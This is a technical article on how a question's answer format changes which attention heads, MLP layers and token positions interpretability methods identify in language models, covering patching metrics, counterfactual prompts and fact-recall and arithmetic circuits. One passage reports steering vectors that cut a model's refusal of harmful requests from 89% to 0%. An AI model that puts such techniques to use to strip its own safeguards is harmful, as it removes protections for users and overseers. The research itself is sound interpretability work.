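# How answer format changes the components that localization finds in language models

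## One question in several formats, and how responsible components are found

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and predicts how it continues. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain these predictions by the network's internal workings. Much of this work is localization, which means finding the components and token positions that cause a given behaviour. Researchers have done this for adding numbers, picking the right name in a sentence, answering science questions and judging grammar. The same question can be asked in several answer formats, which determine the form of both the question and the model's answer. Studies that use different formats often report different components for what looks like the same ability.

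Take the sum of 13 and 25. The table puts it in four formats and gives the token that the model must produce in each. (A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which models read and write. Assume a vocabulary that has a single token for 38.)

| Answer format | Text the model receives | Token it must produce |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze prompt | The sum of 13 and 25 is | 38 |
| Multiple-choice prompt | What is the sum of 13 and 25? A. 36 B. 41 C. 38 D. 35 Answer: | C |
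| Verdict | The sum of 13 and 25 is 38. True or false? Answer: | True |
| Chain-of-thought | What is the sum of 13 and 25? Reason step by step, then answer. | First a word of reasoning, and 38 only at the end |

Only the cloze prompt requires the model to give the number immediately. The multiple-choice prompt requires a letter, which stands for 38 in this prompt and for something else in the next. In the verdict format, the prompt already contains the sum and the model has to check it. A rating from 1 to 5 works similarly, with a digit in place of "True". With chain-of-thought, the model may write "3 plus 5 is 8, 10 plus 20 is 30" before answering, so the final token depends partly on its own earlier text. In the free-text format, the model answers in its own words, and someone has to decide afterwards whether the answer was right.

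### Scoring the candidates or scoring the letter

A question from a multiple-choice test can be given to a model as a multiple-choice prompt or in another format. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) describes both approaches.

In cloze scoring, the prompt contains the question but not the options. The experimenter appends each candidate answer in turn, records the probability the model assigns to it, and counts the most probable candidate as the model's choice. This tends to favor short answers, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below 1. Suppose one candidate is a single token with probability 0.20, and another has two tokens with probabilities 0.50 and 0.32. The raw scores are 0.20 and 0.16, so the short answer is chosen. Length normalization takes the nth root of the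 probability of an n-token answer, which raises the second score to 0.40, so the long answer is chosen instead. Another correction divides the candidate's probability after the question by its probability after the bare word "Answer:", which reduces the advantage of common phrases. Neither correction fully separates how likely a text is as an answer from how likely it is as English.

In multiple-choice scoring, the prompt contains the question and all the labelled options, and the experimenter compares the probabilities of the labels. This takes one run of the model, whereas cloze scoring takes n runs for n candidates, or 2n with the "Answer:" correction. The model can also compare the options with each other. But to produce the right letter, it needs symbol binding, the ability to link an option's content to its label.

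Robinson and colleagues tested that ability by shuffling the options and counting how often a model stuck to the same content. GPT-3 ranked "A" first when A was pizza, and still did after a reshuffle made A French beans. This affects accuracy, and which format gives the higher score depends on the model. On OpenBookQA, a set of school-level science questions, GPT-3 scored 57.4% with the best cloze method and 41.4% with lettered options. Codex, which is GPT-3 with further training on code, scored 65.6% and 83.0% respectively.

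Those models are old, but the point still matters for localization, because there is little sense in looking for the components behind an ability that the model doesn't show. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for localization methods, reports that GPT-2 Small completes 92% of the name-completion sentences correctly but answers only 6% of lettered questions about an object's colour correctly, although the prompt contains the answer. The small Qwen-2.5 0.5B gets all of the colour questions right and 37% of the addition problems. These tasks differ in content as well as format, so the figures don't isolate the effect of format. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a report on a community competition that used the same benchmark, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) used only combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy.

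### The parts of the model that matter here

For every token position, a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) carries along a vector of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer adds to it. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the vector at position i after layer l is

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

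where a is the contribution of the attention heads and f that of the MLP layer. An attention head takes information from the current and earlier positions and writes it into the current one. An MLP layer transforms the vector at a single position without looking at the others. "Component" below means an attention head or an MLP layer. GPT-2 Small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

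After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the final position has access to the whole prompt, which makes it the natural place to look for computations that need all of the input. In every format, information has to reach that position and raise the logit of the answer, whether that is "38", "C" or "True".

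### Patching one component

The basic tool for localization is activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes. It needs two prompts, for example the clean prompt "The sum of 13 and 25 is" and the counterfactual prompt "The sum of 13 and 24 is", whose answer is 37. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the following procedure.

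1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of every component.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and record the logits.
3. Run it on the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component with the value saved in step 1.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from 37 back towards 38, and repeat for the next component.

The usual measure is the logit difference between the two answers:

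$$LD = \text{logit}(38) - \text{logit}(37)$$

Say it is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the counterfactual one, where the model rightly prefers 37. Patching a certain head brings it to 2. To put effects on a common scale, Zhang and Nanda divide the change by the whole gap between the two runs:

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}} = \frac{2-(-4)}{4-(-4)} = 0.75$$

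This one head restores three quarters of the difference. The same formula would compare the logits of "C" and another letter on the multiple-choice prompt, and the logits of "True" and "False" in the verdict format.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons to measure the logit difference between the right and wrong answers rather than the probability of the right one. First, components add to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Second, the difference cancels out anything that boosts both answers equally, such as a component that raises the logits of all numbers. However, a patch that damages the model in general will lower the logit of the wrong answer, which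 was high in the counterfactual run, and this can look like a recovery.

Patching also works in the other direction, by putting counterfactual activations into the clean run to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not equivalent. Restoring behaviour shows that an activation was sufficient, and breaking it shows that the activation was necessary. If component C needs both A and B to work, restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still wrong, while corrupting either one does damage. If A and B are backups for each other, restoring either one helps and corrupting either one does nothing. Two careful experimenters could therefore report different components for the same model and prompt. In both directions, patching only detects components that handle what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of counterfactual prompt partly determines what the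 experiment tests.

Ablation is the broader family of interventions that remove a component's contribution. It replaces the component's output with zeros, with its average over many prompts, or with its value on a counterfactual prompt, which is the same as patching. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that zeros can push the model far outside its normal range of activations. The other two replacements keep it closer to that range and remove only the information that varies from prompt to prompt.

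### From single components to a circuit

To describe how components work together, rather than just list them, researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are the heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that takes in its output. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of a behaviour.

Testing every edge by patching is slow. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges by the count of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, and each needs its own run. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from the gradient, that is, from how steeply the measure responds to a tiny change in the activation. If z is the clean activation on an edge, z′ the counterfactual one and M the measure, the estimated effect of patching the edge is

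$$(z' - z)^{\top}\, \nabla M$$

where the gradient comes from the clean run. With a single number in place of a vector, an activation that goes from 1 to 3 where the slope is −0.5 gets a score of −1. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, obtain the scores of all edges from two forward runs and one backward run. They then sort the edges by the size of the score, ignoring its sign, and keep the top k as the circuit.

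The estimate is rough. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between these scores and the results of real patching (R² of 0.27), although the method still recovered known circuits about as well as slower methods, or better. A straight-line estimate is inaccurate where the true response curves, and an important edge can score almost zero where the slope is flat. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several points between the counterfactual and the clean input (five in their experiments). When they looked for the circuit that makes GPT-2 Small match verbs to their subjects, the version without averaging found only completely unfaithful circuits until they allowed 1,000 edges, a problem the averaged version did not have.

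"Unfaithful" has a precise meaning here. To test a circuit, one runs the model on the clean prompt, sets every edge outside the circuit to its counterfactual value, and checks how much of the behaviour survives. With m for the circuit's score, b for the full model's score on the clean prompt and b′ for its score on the counterfactual prompt, Hanna and colleagues compute

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

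In the running example, b is 4 and b′ is −4, so a circuit that reaches a logit difference of 2.8 has a faithfulness of 6.8/8, or 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aimed for this level with 1–2% of the edges. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Values above 1 are possible because some components work against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out does better than the full model. Mueller and colleagues therefore score how well a method finds the components that help separately from how closely its circuits imitate the model, including its faults. A study of which components help can leave out a head that a study that measures imitation would keep.

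### Comparing two circuits

The standard number for circuit overlap is the Jaccard index, which divides what two circuits share by everything that occurs in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If a cloze circuit and a multiple-choice circuit have 100 edges each and share 40, they contain 160 different edges between them, and the index is 40/160 = 0.25. The index is also 0.25 if the multiple-choice circuit has 400 edges and contains all 100 edges of the cloze circuit, so a difference in size alone can produce a low index.

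Overlap also depends on whether one counts components or the connections between them. Across the tasks that Hanna and colleagues compared in GPT-2 Small, even unrelated circuits had an overlap index of about 0.25 for components, while their index for connections was often between 0.05 and 0.15. An index of 0.25 is therefore ordinary for components but rather high for connections.

Running one task's circuit on the other task is a more telling test. Hanna and colleagues found a node overlap of 0.58 between the circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country. The category circuit recovered 0.61 of the behaviour on the country task, while the country circuit recovered 0.2 of the behaviour on the category task. They conclude that "measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness", and their data support this for middling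 overlaps. Across all pairs of tasks, however, the two measures correlate strongly (0.86 for nodes), so a very low or very high overlap is still informative.

### Evidence that is not causal

Some studies examine a model's activations without intervening on them. One method is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from saved activations, such as whether the sum is 38. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that place in the network, but later components may never use it. This problem is worse in the verdict and multiple-choice prompts, where the token 38 appears in the text, so a probe can detect it at that position whether or not the model has added anything.

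A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few active "features" from a large set. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts on which it is active. If a feature is active on correct sums, that is also only a correlation until someone changes the feature and the output changes as expected. In tests of this kind, Mueller and colleagues found that sparse-autoencoder features did no better than the raw dimensions of the activation. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method that uses interventions to learn its directions, did best.

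### What a different list can mean

If localization finds mostly late MLP layers on the cloze prompt and mostly late attention heads on the multiple-choice prompt, there are at least three possible explanations, and more than one can be true.

The model may compute something different in the multiple-choice format. Of the four options 36, 41, 38 and 35, only 38 ends in 8, so a model could add 3 and 5 and pick 38 without working out the tens. This shortcut is not available with the cloze prompt.

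The model may instead compute 38 the same way both times and differ only in the output stage, the late components that turn an internal decision into the token the format requires. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes something similar in models that grade text, where some heads serve both rating and classification prompts and others serve only one.

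The difference may also come from the measurement. Going from the cloze prompt to the multiple-choice prompt changes the counterfactual prompt and the pair of tokens in the logit difference, and such choices affect the result even when the format stays fixed. Zhang and Nanda detected different heads for the same name-completion task depending on whether they corrupted the prompt with random noise or swapped a name. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known localization studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one aspect of its patching method. Circuits are still not arbitrary. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied such choices for one model on one task and found that circuits of a given size had an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random sets of edges.

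Prompt wording may also affect which circuit is found. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used sentences built from different templates to look for subject–verb agreement circuits in GPT-2 Small. The circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap, even though the task and answer format stayed the same. The researchers interpret this as a real difference inside the model. If they are right, two formats can yield different circuits just because their prompts are worded differently, so a study comparing formats also needs to compare wordings within one format.

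The explanations make different predictions. If only the output stage differs, the two lists should agree up to the point where the model has computed 38, and copying an activation from the cloze run at that point should make the multiple-choice run more likely to choose the letter for 38. If the model uses the last-digit shortcut, the copied 38 may have little effect, and adding an option such as 48 should cause more errors. If the difference comes from the measurement, the lists should become more similar once both formats use matched counterfactual prompts and comparable measures.

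## How the format decides what the measurement can detect

Changing a question's answer format also changes the measurement. The experimenter has to pick tokens that are possible answers in the new format, write a counterfactual prompt in that format, and read activations at positions that exist in it. These choices limit which components can get a high score, regardless of how the model answers the question.

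### The tokens whose logits are compared

On the multiple-choice prompt, the experimenter can compare the logit of "C" with the logit of one wrong letter or with the average over all three wrong letters. The other two formats each have one obvious pair to compare, 38 and 37 for the cloze format and "True" and "False" for the verdict format.

The logit difference between two answer tokens is unaffected by anything that raises both equally, which is useful within one format but a problem when comparing formats. A component that raises "A", "B", "C" and "D" together may be the reason the model answers with a letter instead of writing "38", but the difference between two letters doesn't register it. A broader metric such as the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved, is not enough to find it. If both the original and counterfactual prompts have lettered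 options, the component probably has much the same output in both, so patching it changes little. Finding it would require a counterfactual prompt without lettered options, or an ablation with zeros.

Measuring the probability of the right answer can hide components that work against it, because a probability cannot fall below zero. In Zhang and Nanda's name-completion experiment, the counterfactual run gave the right name an average probability of 0.03, so on average a patch could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for negative effects meant −0.027 or lower. One head that lowers the right name's logit scored −0.022 and was missed, but it was detected when they measured the logit difference instead.

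The starting probability of the right answer also depends on the format. A model that guesses among four letters gives the right one a probability of about 0.25, while the right number on a cloze prompt may start near zero. This matters most for metrics that divide by the starting probability. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) used such a metric to localize arithmetic, and Zhang and Nanda found that dividing by a tiny probability greatly magnified the differences between layers. In the main term of this metric, raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.051 gives 50, and raising it from 0.25 to 0.30 gives 0.2, although both add five percentage points.

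Answers that span several tokens cause another problem. Some models split numbers into digits, so 38 and 37 both start with the token "3", and a logit difference at the end of the cloze prompt compares "3" with itself. The experimenter can choose a counterfactual prompt whose answer has a different first digit, such as 48, but then only measures how the model finds the tens digit. Appending "3" to the prompt and comparing "8" with "7" only measures how it finds the units digit. Adding the log-probabilities of both tokens covers the whole answer, but mixes computations from two positions.

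The multiple-choice prompt avoids this problem because a letter is a single token. The format therefore also affects which models researchers study. Mueller and colleagues looked for circuits in Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 on lettered questions but not on arithmetic, because both models split numbers into digits. Zhang and Nanda, who studied arithmetic in the older GPT-J, limited operands to 250 for addition and subtraction and 23 for multiplication, because larger numbers would have taken several tokens.

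### An invented model with two parts

An invented model with two parts, a selector and a binder, can illustrate the effect of the counterfactual prompt. The clean prompt is "7+5: A) 12, B) 13". The selector adds the numbers and outputs the position of the matching option, which is 1 here. The binder looks up the label at that position, "A", and raises its logit. The measure is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". It is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on each of the counterfactual prompts below, where the right answer is "B".

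Suppose the counterfactual prompt changes the question to "7+6: A) 12, B) 13". The selector now outputs place 2. If the experimenter overwrites that output with the saved place 1, the binder looks up the label there and writes "A", so the measure goes back to 4 and the patching effect is 100%. Overwriting the binder's output with the saved "A" also gives 100%.

Now suppose the counterfactual prompt swaps only the labels, giving "7+5: B) 12, A) 13". The number 12 is still in first place, so the selector outputs place 1 in both runs. Patching the selector therefore changes nothing and recovers 0%, while patching the binder still recovers 100%.

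If half the prompts change the question and half swap the labels, the selector averages 50% and the binder 100%. A 60% cut-off then excludes the selector from the circuit, although the model could not answer without it. If 70% of the prompts changed the question and 30% swapped the labels, the selector would score 70% and stay in.

The cloze version, "7+5=", has no labels, so localization never finds the binder, whichever counterfactual prompt the experimenter uses. It also has no list to select from, so localization would find at most the addition inside the selector. This result would have no component in common with the one from swapped labels, even if the model added 7 and 5 exactly the same way both times.

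Swapping the option texts instead gives "7+5: A) 13, B) 12". If the selector outputs a place, restoring place 1 makes the binder write "A", and the recovery is 100%. But if the selector outputs the sum and the binder finds 12 in the list, the selector's output is 12 in both runs, and patching it recovers nothing.

| Counterfactual prompt | What changes | Selector, if it outputs a place | Selector, if it outputs the sum | Binder |
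|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7+6: A) 12, B) 13 | The question | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 7+5: B) 12, A) 13 | The labels | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 7+5: A) 13, B) 12 | The option texts | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The two versions of the model give the same answer to every prompt in the table, and only the swapped texts tell them apart.

### Counterfactual prompts in real models

Mueller and colleagues looked for something like the selector and the binder in real models. They hypothesized that a model first computes the place of the right option and then retrieves its letter. They used counterfactual prompts that change the place, the letters or both, and changing both separates the two steps. For example, the clean prompt could be "7+5: A) 12, B) 13" and the counterfactual prompt "7+6: C) 12, D) 13". When an activation is copied from the counterfactual run into the clean run, the model should answer "B", the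 clean prompt's letter at place 2, if the activation holds the place, and "D" if it holds the letter.

This test used the easier part of ARC, a set of school science questions, and distributed alignment search to learn which directions to copy. In the best layer, the place prediction was right 88% of the time for Gemma-2 2B and 84% for Llama-3.1 8B. The letter prediction was right 94% and 99% of the time. Copying the whole activation vector worked in some layers but poorly on average, because the vector carries both the place and the letter. The test doesn't show how the models work out which option is right, since the hypothesis takes the place as given.

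Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of which word to change can matter just as much in a completion task. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". The known circuit for this task includes three late heads called "name movers", which copy a name into the output, and four earlier heads that control which name the name movers attend to. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary" and measured the logit difference, they detected three of the four controlling heads but only one name mover. When they replaced the first two names with random ones, they detected all three name movers, two heads that work against them, and none of the controlling heads.

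Every head on both lists belongs to the known circuit, though neither list is complete. The researchers say the lists differ because the first change traces either the right name or its position, while the second keeps the positions fixed and traces only the names. They recommend trying several changes where the task allows it.

Corrupting the prompt with random noise had less predictable effects. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise made the peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times higher than replacing the subject did. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper result, by up to a factor of four, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. On clean sentences, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise, they attended almost equally to the two names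 (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the controlling heads brought back the full logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise.

They still accept noise when no suitable replacement of equal length exists. This could easily affect a comparison of formats if a researcher swaps numbers in the cloze prompt but uses noise for longer options.

Later work has found similar sensitivity in automated circuit discovery. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that changing only the noise strength changes the circuit found in GPT-2 Small. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) tested attribution patching on the name-completion task and got different circuits by changing only the names. Wu and colleagues have since reduced the variation between prompt samples, though they regard the dependence on sentence templates as a shortcoming of the models themselves.

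A circuit's score also depends on whether the method used to find it matches the method used to test it. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Mueller and colleagues looked for circuits that answer lettered multiple-choice questions about an object's colour. Circuits found with counterfactual activations deviated from the full model by 0.07, on a scale where 0 is best, and those found with average activations deviated by 0.21. But the test also used counterfactual activations, so it favoured the circuits found that way.

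The counterfactual appears to matter less in some cases. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of corrupting the input when looking for the circuit that ESM-3, a language model for proteins, uses to identify repeated sequences. The choice affected the size of the circuit more than its mechanism. This is probably because all four corruptions target the same property, the repeat, whereas changing a question and swapping its labels target different ones. If so, experimenters have some freedom in how they remove a piece of information, but need to be careful about which piece they remove.

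### Contrast prompts without lettered options

Some methods compare two sets of prompts instead of matched pairs, and the two sets can differ in format. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such a difference. Its method changes a model's behaviour by adding vectors to the residual stream. It builds the vectors from pairs of sparse-autoencoder features that are in neighbouring selected layers, are active together and point in similar directions. It scores each pair by how much more often the pair is active on target prompts than on contrast prompts, and keeps the top 30.

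One task was to reduce sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B. The target prompts were multiple-choice questions in which a user states an opinion, and the measure was the drop in the probability of the answer that agrees with the user. Another was to make the model's continuations of ordinary web text less toxic. In most conditions, the researchers kept the target prompts fixed and changed only the contrast prompts. In the last, they randomly divided the prompts into new target and contrast sets. Overlap in the table is the Jaccard index between each circuit's edges and those of the original circuit.

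| Contrast prompts | Drop in sycophancy | Overlap | Drop in toxicity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | 0.070 | 1.00 | 0.167 | 1.00 |
| New draw from the same domain | 0.014 | 0.20 | 0.191 | 0.82 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.170 | 0.36 |
| OpenWebText (web pages) | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.118 | 0.07 |
| New random split, average of two | 0.073 | 0.22 | 0.175 | 0.43 |

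When the contrast prompts were running text, the method stopped working for sycophancy but still worked for toxicity. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute the failure to the contrast prompts' lack of a multiple-choice format, and the scoring rule makes this plausible. Suppose one feature pair responds to lettered options and is active on 90% of the target prompts, while a pair related to sycophancy is active on 40%. If the contrast prompts also have lettered options, the first pair scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and the second might score 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If the contrast prompts are Wikipedia articles, the first pair scores 0.9 and the second at most 0.4. Pairs that respond to the format can then fill all 30 slots.

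The experiment doesn't prove this, however. Wikipedia articles differ from the target prompts in content as well as format, since they contain no user with an opinion. The effect also fell to 0.014 with the new draw from the same domain, below the 0.02 that the researchers treat as noise, so a matching domain was not enough to make the method work. With running text, the search did return features, but the vectors built from them had no useful effect. A cleaner test would keep the opinions and remove only the letters, but none of the five conditions does this.

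### The position at which activations are read

On the multiple-choice prompt, a model can add 13 and 25 as soon as it has read them, check each option against the sum as that option appears, and gather the result at the final position. Patching only the final position can miss the earlier steps. Zhang and Nanda, for example, follow Stolfo and colleagues in patching MLP layers only at the last token in their arithmetic experiments.

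Analysis at the last token favours components in the output stage. In prompts of equal length that end in "Answer:", the last token is the same colon in the clean and the counterfactual prompt. Activations at the colon are identical in both runs until an attention head brings in information from a position where the prompts differ. Patching a component at the colon before that point has no effect, so the component scores zero even if it does the addition at another position.

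Late components at the colon have the opposite advantage. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, an activation saved from the clean run already reflects the clean components that fed into it, so restoring it can bring back the behaviour without restoring those earlier components. This is why the binder in the invented model recovers 100% with every counterfactual prompt.

A study that looks only at the last position can miss heads that matter at earlier positions, as one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments shows. A four-layer model had to complete the documentation of a Python function with the name of the next argument. When they patched heads at all positions and measured the logit difference, they detected three heads at the position where the argument appears in the function's definition, all in the first layer, and four at the last position, all in the last two layers. When they used probability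 as the metric, only two of the late heads remained.

With free text, the experimenter also has to choose whether to read the last token of the prompt or the first token of the answer. To study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses harmful requests, Saadatinia and colleagues read the first generated token, because they think the last prompt token mainly reflects what the request is about. Their vectors cut the refusal rate from 89% to 0%, while the rate was 92% with a method that changes a single layer at the same strength. Saadatinia and colleagues also used different contrast prompts and changed more layers, so it is unclear how much the token position contributed to the difference.

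Patching every position avoids the bias towards the last one, but automated methods often add up an edge's scores over all positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) describe two errors this causes. Scores with opposite signs cancel out, so an edge with +100 at one position and −95 at another gets a total of 5. Small effects at many positions can also outweigh a large effect at one. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, preventing cancellation replaced 17.1% of the edges ranked in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when they changed only the data sample. They found a difference of similar size for the second error.

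The second error could affect formats unequally because multiple-choice prompts are longer. For example, an edge with an effect of 3 at each of 30 positions totals 90 and ranks above an edge with an effect of 50 at a single position. On an 8-token cloze prompt, the first edge would total 24 and rank below the second.

Scoring each position separately requires positions that correspond between prompts. If swapping two option texts puts "dark green" where "brown" was, every token between the two options may shift by one position, and the experimenter could copy a label's activation onto a bracket. Zhang and Nanda avoided this in their factual-recall experiments by collecting 145 pairs of equal-length prompts. Mueller and colleagues choose positions by their role, such as the last token or the letter of the right option, wherever they appear.

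Haklay and colleagues extend this idea to the whole prompt. They divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They add up an edge's scores within each span and average the totals over the prompts. In experiments with two models and three tasks, this gave a better trade-off between circuit size and faithfulness than ignoring positions. Spans that a language model defined and applied worked about as well as those made by hand.

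Spans also allow partial matching between prompts in different formats. The two numbers and the final token occur in both the cloze and the multiple-choice prompt, but the option texts and labels occur only in the multiple-choice prompt. Comparing only the shared spans therefore leaves out the positions where the model may check the options and read their labels. Comparing only the final token mostly captures the output stage, which has to differ between formats anyway.

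## Components found when the model completes a sentence

Early research on how language models recall facts and add numbers mostly used cloze prompts. These are convenient because the next token is the answer, so the experimenter can patch an activation and immediately measure the effect.

### Recalling a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements to complete, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle". They added random noise to the input vectors of the subject ("The Space Needle"), restored the activation from the noise-free run at one position and layer at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. This method, called causal tracing, is activation patching that corrupts the input with noise instead of using a counterfactual prompt.

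The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring activations helped most at the last token of the prompt in the last layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first result is unsurprising because the model outputs the answer at that position. At the last subject token, restoring the activation at layer 15 alone recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention was more important at the last token of the prompt.

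Meng and colleagues then froze the MLP layers at the subject in their corrupted state and repeated the restoration. Restoring clean activations in the lowest layers no longer helped, so their effect must have depended on the MLP layers above them. Freezing attention did not have this effect. The researchers concluded that middle MLP layers take in the subject's name and add what the model has memorized about it, and that attention later copies this information to the last token.

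Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined at which layers information reaches the last position. They used about 1,200 statements each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple". Their method, attention knockout, prevents the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a few neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35–45%. The last position therefore receives the relation ("is owned by") first and the information about the subject later.

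To see what the subject's last token contains by then, Geva and colleagues converted its activation into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, the way the model does after its last layer. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They counted how many of the top 50 tokens occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's input vectors. They also set MLP or attention outputs to zero for ten layers at a time, and found that most of the increase came from early MLP layers.

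In the final step, upper attention heads extracted the requested attribute from the enriched subject in about 70% of predictions. Many of these heads had mappings from subjects to attributes in their own weights, so they did more than copy information from the MLP layers.

### How later work changed this picture

The result partly depends on the model family. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports much the same structure in GPT-J as in GPT-2 XL, with additional attention activity in the earliest layers that probably serves to recognize the subject's name. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers were most important in GPT-type models, while attention was more important than MLP layers in Qwen-type models. Two studies of fact recall can therefore report different components even if both use cloze prompts.

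The evidence for particular layers has also weakened. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that causal tracing usually restores several adjacent layers at once, five by default in that study and ten in one of its examples. A peak at layer 15 therefore reflects the effect of restoring a group of layers around layer 15.

As further evidence for their account, Meng and colleagues showed that they could change a fact by rewriting the weights of a single middle MLP layer. On a standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, up from 22.2% before editing. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that the best layers to edit are often not the ones that tracing identifies, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact is stored.

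Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer an explanation in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They used a two-stage procedure to look for the layers a subject must pass through before the model can give the right attribute, with 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

1. Take the subject's activation at some layer and copy it into all higher layers at the subject's position. The earliest layer at which the model still answers correctly marks the end of the necessary processing.
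2. Below that point, skip as many layers as possible. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the skipped layers receive activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need them.

The necessary processing ended on average at layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen, which agrees with the earlier work. However, most facts needed several layers, and 33% of the paths in Llama and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. When Hochman and colleagues allowed the path to end later, they found a second working path for over 80% of the facts in both models. These paths were longer and ended around layer 14 in Llama and 18 in Qwen.

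If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any step that information about the subject has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there. That would explain the mismatch between tracing and editing results.

It is unclear whether the models use the alternative paths normally or only when an experimenter blocks the usual one. The depth of these paths also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received an earlier state of Angela Merkel's own representation instead of Bill Gates's, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average rather than 13.9, while the main paths hardly changed. The evidence is still consistent with enrichment followed by extraction, but not with the claim that a fact is stored in one particular layer.

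### Adding two numbers

For arithmetic, the important MLP layers are at the last token of the prompt, whereas in a prompt about the Space Needle they are at the end of the subject's name. Stolfo and colleagues traced prompts with simple calculations and found that attention carries information about the operands and the operator to the last token, where late MLP layers produce the result. In "The sum of 13 and 25 is", the important MLP layers would be at "is".

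The architecture doesn't force this difference, since a model could already add the numbers at "25" and pass on 38.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that individual neurons in these MLP layers respond to simple numerical patterns, such as an operand in a certain range or a result with a certain remainder, and raise the logits of answers that fit. They found no procedure like column addition. For 13 + 25, one neuron might raise the logits of results between 30 and 40 and another those of results that end in 8, so 38 is the only answer that gets a boost from both. This changes what the late MLP layers are thought to do, but not their place in the circuit.

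Fact recall and addition thus rely on different circuits even when the answer format is the same. Comparing fact recall on cloze prompts with arithmetic on multiple-choice prompts would confound the effect of the task with the effect of the format.

### The same fact requested in different words

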